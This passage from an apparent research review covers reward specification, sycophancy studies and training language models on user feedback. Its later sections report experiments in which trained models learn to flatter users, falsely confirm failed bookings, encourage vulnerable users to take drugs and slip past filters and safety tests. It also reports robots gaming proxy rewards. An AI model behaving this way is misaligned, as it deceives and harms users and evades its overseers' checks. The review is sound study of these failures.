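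Users soon reached the limit of what they could express, even though the experiment gave them nearly ideal conditions. They could see the effects of a change within moments, and the researchers judged the result by each user's own taste, without measuring what happened to the commenters whose remarks disappeared.

### What people leave out of a brief

A comment filter needs only a few sentences of instruction, but people now give AI systems projects that take hours or days. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals at Google to write two briefs for a months-long project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. The researchers chose "lead users" in von Hippel's sense, people who already delegate long tasks to AI.

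The briefs for AI averaged 346 words and those for colleagues 175. Participants used most of the extra words to control the AI system's work. All of them told it in detail what to produce, and half listed the sources it should use. Many also told it when to stop and check with them. One asked it to wait for approval of its search criteria before it began a literature review. Participants gave colleagues a general aim and some open questions, and trusted them to work out the rest.

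One software engineer illustrated the difference with a project that needs a database. An AI system told only to "use a database" might choose a powerful product that would be very hard to maintain, while a good colleague would realise that the team needed something simple. Ease of maintenance is the sort of requirement that people forget to write down, and the engineer could name it only because the problem was familiar. The engineer also said that colleagues have to work out requirements that are unspoken and "probably unexplored", meaning that the person giving the instructions may not have thought of them.

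Writing more doesn't fully solve underspecification, because people can't write down a requirement that has never occurred to them. It can also backfire, as Yang and colleagues found with long lists of requirements. Petridis and colleagues never ran the briefs, so their study shows what experienced users expect to go wrong, but not whether the longer briefs would have produced better work.

The participants said their ideal AI collaborator would question the brief before starting, pointing out ambiguities and objecting to unclear requests. They also wanted it to spare them the effort of motivating a colleague. The researchers suggest that a system could first produce a rough draft of the final result or do a quick trial run of the whole project. Either would let people react to something concrete, which the beginners in Rani and colleagues' study did very well.

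### Checking a reward against its author's preferences

If people recognise good behaviour more easily than they describe it, a tool could use their judgments to check a specification that somebody else has written. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks several examples of behaviour, and the tool ranks the same examples by how much reward each would earn. The score is

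$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs that are tied only in the reward's ranking or only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers look reasonable. Now consider a car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10%. Its average reward is

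$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4,$$

which is more than the parked car gets. Most people would leave the car parked. With four options there are six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the score is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The score warns the designer that something is wrong, and the pair in dispute shows what it is.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning, using the Hungry Thirsty game. Participants chose the better of two ready-made reward functions. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% when they also saw the scores. Without the scores, more than half of the participants did no better than guessing. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's true measure, so the score was based on perfect preferences. A real user's ranking would contain mistakes,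 and making it would take time that the researchers did not count.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. Eleven practitioners each tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers played the expert and compared pairs of video clips by hand. Agents trained on the reward functions of the six people who saw the score touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

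The difference is large but comes from very few people. The standard error for the group without the score was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is only possible if one person's function worked nearly every time and the others' hardly ever did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have been roughly half as large. People who had the score also did only slightly less work, adjusting their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the rest. Muslimani and colleagues therefore went on to train a reward model directly on the expert's comparisons.

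Both experiments divide the work sensibly, because someone who knows the task judges examples while a practitioner does the numerical work. A nurse could rank ten sets of handover notes without knowing what a reward function is. But the method checks a specification only against its author's preferences. If the nurse prefers notes that leave out medication changes, a reward function that favours such notes will get an excellent score.

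### One situation at a time

The experts in Booth and colleagues' study had trouble writing one function for every layout. An older remedy is to let people write a separate function for each situation and have software combine them. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tried this with online crowd workers in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), so their evidence is about lay people. In one task, workers set how far a robot arm should stay from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

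Averaging the answers would be a bad way to combine them. A function that someone wrote for a room without a vase contains a number for vases, but that number is arbitrary because it made no difference in that room. The software instead treats each function as evidence about what the person really wants. Write $\theta$ for the true reward, $\tilde\theta_i$ for the function that the person wrote for situation $M_i$, and $N$ for the number of situations. Then

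$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_1, \dots, \tilde\theta_N) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i).$$

The last term is high when the behaviour that $\tilde\theta_i$ produces in situation $M_i$ is also good under $\theta$. The vase therefore affects this term only in rooms that have one.

Across the two main experiments, the method took 51% less time than writing a single function for all the situations at once. It also reduced regret, the amount by which the robot's behaviour in new situations fell short of the best possible, by 70%. The advantage was greatest when each situation contained three or four of the five relevant features. It disappeared when every situation contained all five, because the person then had to weigh all of them at once. With very few or very many situations, the method did not save time but still produced better results.

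This is encouraging for user specification, because people at work usually meet problems one at a time. Each ward in a hospital could describe what it needs, and nobody would have to imagine every ward at once. But Ratner and colleagues showed their participants the correct behaviour and asked them only to reproduce it. They also assumed that every function came from the same underlying wishes. If two wards wanted different things, that assumption would be false, and the software would look for a compromise when it should report a conflict.

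### Systems that ask

Specifying one situation at a time works only if somebody thinks of the right situations. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the system choose them. After a designer writes a reward function, their program considers many different rewards the designer might have meant. It then searches for a new situation in which the designer's answer would best tell them apart, and prompts the designer to write a function that works there too.

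They tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who wrote reward functions for a simulated car changing lanes. Over four rounds, the situations the program chose led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than random situations or crowded ones that looked difficult. The experts' earlier reward functions had often handled crowded roads already. In one example, the program found a crash on a road with only two other cars.

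Something similar could help someone writing a prompt. The clinic's scheduling system could ask the manager whether to use the upstairs consulting room for a patient in a wheelchair, and the manager would immediately see the missing requirement. That question is much easier to answer than "Is there anything else I should know?", for which the manager would have to think of the requirement without help.

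For long written briefs, though, Petridis and colleagues offer evidence only that people want such questions. They didn't measure how much the answers would improve the work. The simulator that He and Dragan used could generate any traffic situation they wanted to include. They point out that a robot may still fail unexpectedly if the real world differs drastically from the situations available during design. For example, a system can't ask about stairs if nothing in its data suggests that the building has any.

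### Language models that write the rewards

Designers can now leave much of this work to a language model, which reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. Another program trains a simulated robot on each one, and the model revises the code based on the results. These reward functions typically score far higher than those people write by hand.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh released in October 2026, compares six of these methods and introduces two better ones. Two of the researchers also checked whether a high score means good behaviour by watching videos of the trained robots and rating whether each one had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally.

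For simple jobs such as pressing a button, their ratings of completion correlated well with the benchmark's scores, at 0.78. The correlation fell to 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Among 67 trained humanoids, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. Some flailed when they were supposed to walk or crawl. One assistance robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

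The language models were only part of the problem. People had written the score, and it was a poor proxy for walking. Two simple programs that the researchers wrote by hand earned about as much as the trained robots, though one made the humanoid hop along facing backwards and the other made it rock on the spot. A language model that searches for high-scoring rewards puts more optimisation pressure on such a proxy, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

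One method uses a second AI model instead of the benchmark's score to judge the robot from images. This creates a different weakness, because an image of a robot scratching an arm doesn't show how hard it is pressing. In some videos the camera angle hid the outcome, and the AI judge rated them anyway. People discovered this only when they watched the videos and made new ones from a better angle. The researchers also found mistakes in the written task descriptions, which better-written rewards would not have corrected.

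Adding "and do it naturally" to the task would rule out the flailing humanoids, which both raters disliked, but it would help less in other cases. The raters' judgments correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had completed its task but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally, and they were often unsure of their own ratings for the robot arms. The raters were colleagues who had worked on the same project, and the patients such robots are supposed to help might well disagree even more.

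## Experiments on what users approve of and whether it serves them

Users rate an answer before its later effects appear, and other people affected by it don't rate it at all. Researchers have therefore compared ratings with other measures, such as whether the answers were true and what people decided after reading them.

### Early evidence from annotators

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which was closer to the user's own views. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the annotator had preferred, and was right 71% of the time. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature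 changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers also asked crowd workers to choose between two replies to a user with a mistaken belief, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. Workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes came from being fooled and had little to do with vanity. Better-informed annotators might make fewer of these mistakes, but they would not change which replies users prefer.

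A small bias in a judge can matter a lot when replies are optimised to satisfy that judge. For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma, Tong and colleagues generated 4,096 replies from a model they had told to be sycophantic, then used a reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best. It picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, in the cases where none of the replies was truthful.

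### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people receiving advice from AI. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves as the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's verdict was that the poster was in the wrong, while GPT-4o's answer was that they were not. Each participant read an AI answer that supported one verdict or the other. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

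In both experiments, participants who received sycophantic answers rated them about 9% higher in quality than the other group rated theirs, and were 13% more inclined to use the system again. They also felt more certain that they were in the right. They were 28% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, when the dispute was imaginary and 10% less willing when it was real.

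The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, in which some participants believed that a person had written the answer. They trusted it more than participants who thought it came from an AI system, but sycophancy affected both groups' judgment about equally. The *Science* version also reports that half of the participants apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice.

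Participants didn't seem to notice the bias. They described the chatbot with words such as "objective" and "fair" about equally often whichever version they had used. If users can't tell that an adviser is taking their side, they can't rate it lower for doing so.

But these experiments compare a chatbot that approves of the user with one that disapproves. People predictably prefer the first, and 9% is a modest margin when the second tells them they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people in their tests often read neutral answers as approval. The real conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants were presumably in the right and had little to apologise for. The imaginary disputes are better evidence that the advice was bad, though they didn't involve anyone's actual relationships.

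### A choice of three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to briefly discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

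The people who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say their favourite gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. The vote therefore doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

Wanting to feel understood is a good reason to choose a chatbot, so the choice alone doesn't show that people chose badly. It may come from the conflict between impulse and reflection that Kleinberg and colleagues model, but the experiment ended before participants had time to reconsider.

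In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. However, they were less satisfied with their social lives outside the experiment, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

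That difference is small, and the researchers detected no difference in how much time users spent with other people or in their emotional well-being. The researchers had also chosen topics on which the user was considering something unwise, where uncritical support is most likely to do harm. Still, they found no lasting benefit to accompany the higher ratings.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing the other side. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that Cheng and colleagues may partly have measured a disapproving chatbot making people more contrite, as well as a flattering one making them less so.

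### Four versions of one assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The default persona had no special instructions. The objective persona had to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. The mildly sycophantic persona looked for reasons to support the user and criticised only gently, and the strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

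The researchers first tested the four versions with a simulated user who repeatedly pushed for wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers then ran two studies with people. In one, 200 participants discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In the other, 198 participants wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after getting feedback.

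| Measure | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Correct answers to neutral knowledge questions | 53% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Satisfaction relative to the objective version (five-point scale) | 0 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions in which the user's opinion changed | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
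| Discussions in which the user's confidence fell | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Improvement in writing score (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge (second row), so the large differences in the first row come from how much they gave in. Participants nevertheless found the objective version the least satisfying and least respectful, and trusted it less than the default.

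The results in the last three rows are much closer. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. Users of the objective version were more likely than users of the default to lose confidence in their opinions, though this result became less certain after a correction for testing many outcomes. Whether losing confidence is good or bad for someone depends on whether they had been too confident, which the study didn't measure.

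The finding on writing is weaker than it may look. Feedback raised scores by 0.30 points on average. The final scores of people using the objective version could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.13 points lower to 0.18 points higher than those of people using the default. The experiment could therefore have missed a real advantage half as large as the average improvement. The emails were also short and fairly easy, and another AI model graded them.

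Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so no participant favored a false answer over a true one. Participants may have disliked the objective version's manner. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement. Agreement raised ratings of quality, while warmth made no clear difference. Manner is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the experiment did not test every way an assistant can be brusque.

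A developer who chose among these versions by user satisfaction would reject the objective one. Users would see no obvious loss in their emails or policy discussions. They would discover what they had given up only when they pressed the assistant on something they were wrong about, and they might not notice even then.

### When sycophantic advice still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether people decide better with a sycophantic adviser than with none. Each of their 1,510 participants faced ten of 30 decisions, which ranged from estimating someone's tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or chatted for about three minutes with one of two chatbots before deciding. One chatbot behaved much like an ordinary commercial assistant, while the other had instructions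 to help people feel confident in their leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the chats brought users who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The gap between their decisions was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and 0.22 smaller with one, a reduction of about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the gap would widen, as would be expected if users took such advice at face value. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

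Conlon and Schwardmann think people picked up useful information and made allowances for the flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, which fits this explanation because they would know better what to expect. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot mentioned more facts. These are only correlations, though, and a narrower gap isn't always an improvement. There is no correct amount to give a stranger, so only the gain in accuracy clearly shows that the advice helped.

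The second chatbot was made more sycophantic. The gap between the groups barely narrowed, and the chatbot gave the correct answer less often. Participants also rated it slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but here users' ratings favoured the better adviser. They also did so when users rated GPT-5.2 0.18 points higher for usefulness than the older GPT-4o.

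Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to test whether the market is rewarding flattery. All the models, on average, favoured what the user was already leaning towards, but they had not become more sycophantic since 2024. The researchers found little sign that users' choices are pushing companies towards more distorted advice. They add that this may not hold for political beliefs and conflicts between groups.

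### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments using different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly find that a sycophantic adviser can be better than none. Cheng and colleagues compare a sycophantic adviser with a critical one, and Ibrahim and colleagues compare it with a neutral one. A sycophantic adviser could be more helpful than no adviser but less helpful than either of these.

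Approval also seems to level off as sycophancy increases. Users in Naveed and Fain's experiment preferred the default version to the objective one, but making the default more sycophantic did not raise approval further. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra sycophancy slightly lowered approval. If this pattern is general, developers who follow ratings will make their systems about as agreeable as they are now and then stop, although the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew shows that a company can overshoot. Even the present level is not harmless. Under pressure, Naveed and Fain's default version was 22 percentage points less accurate than the objective one.

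The type of task also matters. Many of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied paid a bonus for doing well, so participants had a reason to want good information. Someone describing a quarrel may mainly want support, and much of the harm from bad advice falls on a person who isn't in the conversation. This difference fits the theory that user specification should work better when the effects fall on the user.

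Ratings also depend on what users know when they give them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might give the user false beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

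The share of positive ratings was well below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message that Claude had drafted. But it was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. People marked Claude down for harm they had noticed, and someone who holds a false belief hasn't noticed that it is false. The study is a useful check on the experiments because it covers real users with real problems. It can't show that the risky features caused the higher ratings, because the conversations differed in many other ways and the data include only people who chose to give a rating.

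Early approval may also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues spent a month comparing the effects of AI that sought a relationship with the user and AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI slightly improved people's mood, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A rating from the first day would have overstated the long-term value. However, the appeal of sycophancy does not always fade. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by their chatbot over the three weeks.

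### Short studies of paid participants

Most of these experiments recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Cheng and colleagues paid $2.50 for a 12-minute survey. Conlon and Schwardmann offered a bonus for staying engaged and on topic, which ordinary users don't get. Ibrahim and colleagues gave people an extra $10 for finishing all 12 conversations, and 84% of those with a chatbot finished. The high completion rate helps the statistics, but because people were paid to continue, the experiment can't show who would have stopped using a chatbot that annoyed them or who would have used a flattering one every night.

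Paid participants also answer every question, whereas feedback in a real product, such as the hearts in Meta's chatbot, comes from the few users who choose to give it. If lonely or delighted users give feedback more often than others, a developer's training data could favour sycophancy more than these experiments suggest. The data could favour sycophancy less if people mostly give feedback to complain about errors.

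Many of the outcomes are intentions or feelings. Cheng and colleagues asked how willing people were to apologise, which doesn't show whether they did so or whether the relationship recovered. They also turned away 881 of the 1,713 people recruited for the live chats, mostly because they couldn't recall a conflict of the right kind, so the results apply to a fairly specific sort of dispute.

Longer studies of real users have different problems. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But only 439 users answered the second survey. The study also didn't assign people to use the service, so those whose lives were already getting lonelier may have turned to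 it for company.

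## Laboratory experiments that train models on user feedback

Most of the chatbots in the experiments on approval flattered people because researchers had told them to. Those experiments can't show whether a model would learn to flatter people without being told to if a developer trained it on users' reactions. To find out, researchers have to collect users' reactions, train the model on them, and then see how users react to the changed model.

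### From a conversation to a training signal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a hiking checklist, gets one without rain gear, writes "add something for rain", and copies the second list into their phone. A developer can split the log of this conversation into pieces, each containing the conversation so far, the model's answer and what the user did next. The developer then has to judge each answer from the user's reaction to it.

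Explicit ratings are the easiest kind of user feedback to train on. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes answers more likely if they got a thumbs-up and less likely if they got a thumbs-down. It suits chat products because it works with ratings of single answers, so nobody has to compare answers.

The follow-up message gives the developer more information, since "add something for rain" shows what was wrong with the first list. A developer can treat it as only a thumbs-down, or use its content to produce a better first answer and train the model to give that answer.

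Copying the list is implicit feedback, as is the time someone spends reading it. Users give this feedback without any effort, but the developer has to guess what it means, because people copy text when it is useful and also when they want to show a friend how bad it is.

### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

The founding experiment used ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It talked to simulated users, which were themselves language models, and these gave each conversation a good or bad rating. The researchers trained the model on the ratings with KTO, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They did so in four settings:

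- In therapy-style chats, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and even to advise them on how to go about it.
- In travel booking, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to report a successful booking, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice on a risky choice, such as whether to try smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
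- In political conversations, the user's question revealed an opinion, and the model learned to agree strongly with it, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because KTO has no sophisticated way to search for new tactics and the original model almost never behaved like this. Small random differences between the model's answers were enough to show which kinds of answer got better feedback. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

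Not everyone in a therapy chat would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with only some users who did. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them to take drugs while giving everyone else sensible advice. Other cues that distinguished the two groups also worked, so the result didn't depend on the word "gullible".

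A small minority is enough because the model can treat users differently, earning good ratings from the 98% by behaving well and from the 2% by behaving badly. This also makes the problem hard to find. If the model misbehaved with every vulnerable user and no one else, a person who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no misbehavior. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

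### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the harmful behaviour had been fixed.

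They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The filters often helped, but none was consistently best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the traveller will discover by the time they reach the airport.

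The GPT-4o-mini filter failed in booking and in advice on risky choices because it often missed the subtler tactics. In therapy and political chats it removed much of the harmful material, but a model trained only on the borderline conversations that got through still became harmful.

Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help much either. Its written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although the researchers had never trained it on such reasoning. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

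### How much simulated users can show

The researchers programmed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on user feedback will learn to exploit this weakness if it exists, but not how many real people have it. The setting with risky choices was especially artificial because users who took the harmful option then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly.

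Real feedback is also much scarcer. If users rate one reply in a thousand, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot, a million replies yield about 1,000 ratings, of which roughly 20 would come from a vulnerable 2% of users. That may be too few to learn from, but a company with a billion replies would have about 20,000 such ratings.

Williams and colleagues did not test their models on real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. Those ratings came from outside evaluators, about whom a model usually knows nothing. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, which gives a model more to exploit.

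*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in tasks that included sales and social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception. The researchers also found evidence that the gains carried over to real people's preferences, which makes it harder to dismiss the whole line of work as an artefact of simulation. However, winning over an audience is a different objective from helping the person who asked.

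### Learning from what users write

Liu and colleagues tested whether using the content of users' complaints improves training. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original question alone or with the complaint included. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of new answers.

On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people for testing, using the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons. With complaints from WildChat, Mistral's score rose from 5.77 to 6.32 out of 10. On WildBench, which contains longer and more complex requests from real users, using the complaint gave worse results in all four comparisons, and Mistral's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess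 unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

Part of the disappointment may come from how researchers score answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in which the one revised with the user's comment fixed a planted error and the one revised without it did not. An AI judge preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time when a large model had written both, and 81% when a small one had. Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, so they may have underestimated the value of comments. But GPT-4 judged both of their benchmarks, so a general bias against comments doesn't explain why comments helped on one and hurt on the other.

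Jin and colleagues had more success with a similar method, in which a model rewrites its earlier answer according to the user's comment and then trains on the rewrite. The method, combined with a profile of the user, had an overall win rate of 54.9% on a test based on WildChat. The win rate was higher on opening requests (60.3%) than on follow-ups (52.6%).

### Self-distillation

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) presents a way to train a model on users' replies without rewritten answers, a reward model or labels. It builds on the observation that a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the user's reply. The method trains the model to respond as it would have with that hindsight. The paper calls this self-distillation because the model is its own teacher.

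In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. Training then goes as follows:

1. The program computes how likely the model was to write each token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer.
2. It puts the user's complaint into the prompt as a hint and computes the same probabilities again for the same answer.
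3. It makes tokens that became more likely with the hint more likely in future, and the others less likely.

Write $x$ for the conversation before the answer, $y_i$ for the answer's $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it, $o$ for the user's reply and $\pi$ for the model's probability. The size of each adjustment depends on

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

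If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.03, then $A_i = \log(0.03/0.6) \approx -3$, which strongly discourages the model from continuing. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its value is only about 0.05, so the model hardly changes that part. An irrelevant reply, such as a question about 27 times 4, barely changes most of the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A thumbs-down, by contrast, would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

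Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. They also trained one model on 14,000 conversations picked from WildChat at random. These are the scores for two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B:

| Test | 8B before | 8B, selected chats | 8B, random chats | 4B before | 4B, selected chats |
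|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Most of the gains were modest, but they required no annotators and came from conversation logs that companies already have. Training the 4B model to imitate the answers in the same logs cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' replies.

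None of these tests measures flattery or deception. Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises whatever the user privately wants from the answer, which is reassuring only if the user wants something good. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

The training data also made manipulation harder to learn. The answers in the logs came from older OpenAI models, so the model in training could not try a tactic on a user and see whether it worked. It could in a second experiment, which used simulated users with style preferences. After the model had 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) extends the idea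 by also giving the model a running set of guesses about the user's preferences. Adapting this quickly helps a user who wants shorter emails, but nothing in the method would slow it down for a user who wants to hear that they can stop taking their medication.

### Mouse and eye movements

Most users never rate or comment on a model's answers, but nearly all of them scroll. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read answers from language models, and used webcams to track their gaze. A program given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time. Adding the recordings raised accuracy to 64%, and mouse data contributed more than gaze.

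Training small models on predictions that used mouse data but not gaze improved their answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by an AI judge. Training on text-only predictions improved them by 0.12 points. The signal works largely because people spend longer on answers they like, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating that kind of behaviour as a measure of benefit. People may also object to a chatbot that tracks their mouse or eyes.

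### Users who thank the assistant for failing

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied prolonged training on the reactions of users who don't always notice or report a failure. Very small models did 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have succeeded. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, some lasting a simulated year.

In a shopping task, users knew whether they had got the right product, and a separate program classified their reactions as positive or negative. One version of the program counted polite remarks from users who had given up as signs of success, although in testing it had mistaken only 2.9% of negative reactions for positive ones. Three of five models collapsed after training on those failures on the first night. A stricter version ignored reactions without a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five models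 close to the performance of models trained on the true outcome, but it left so few examples to learn from that the models later declined.

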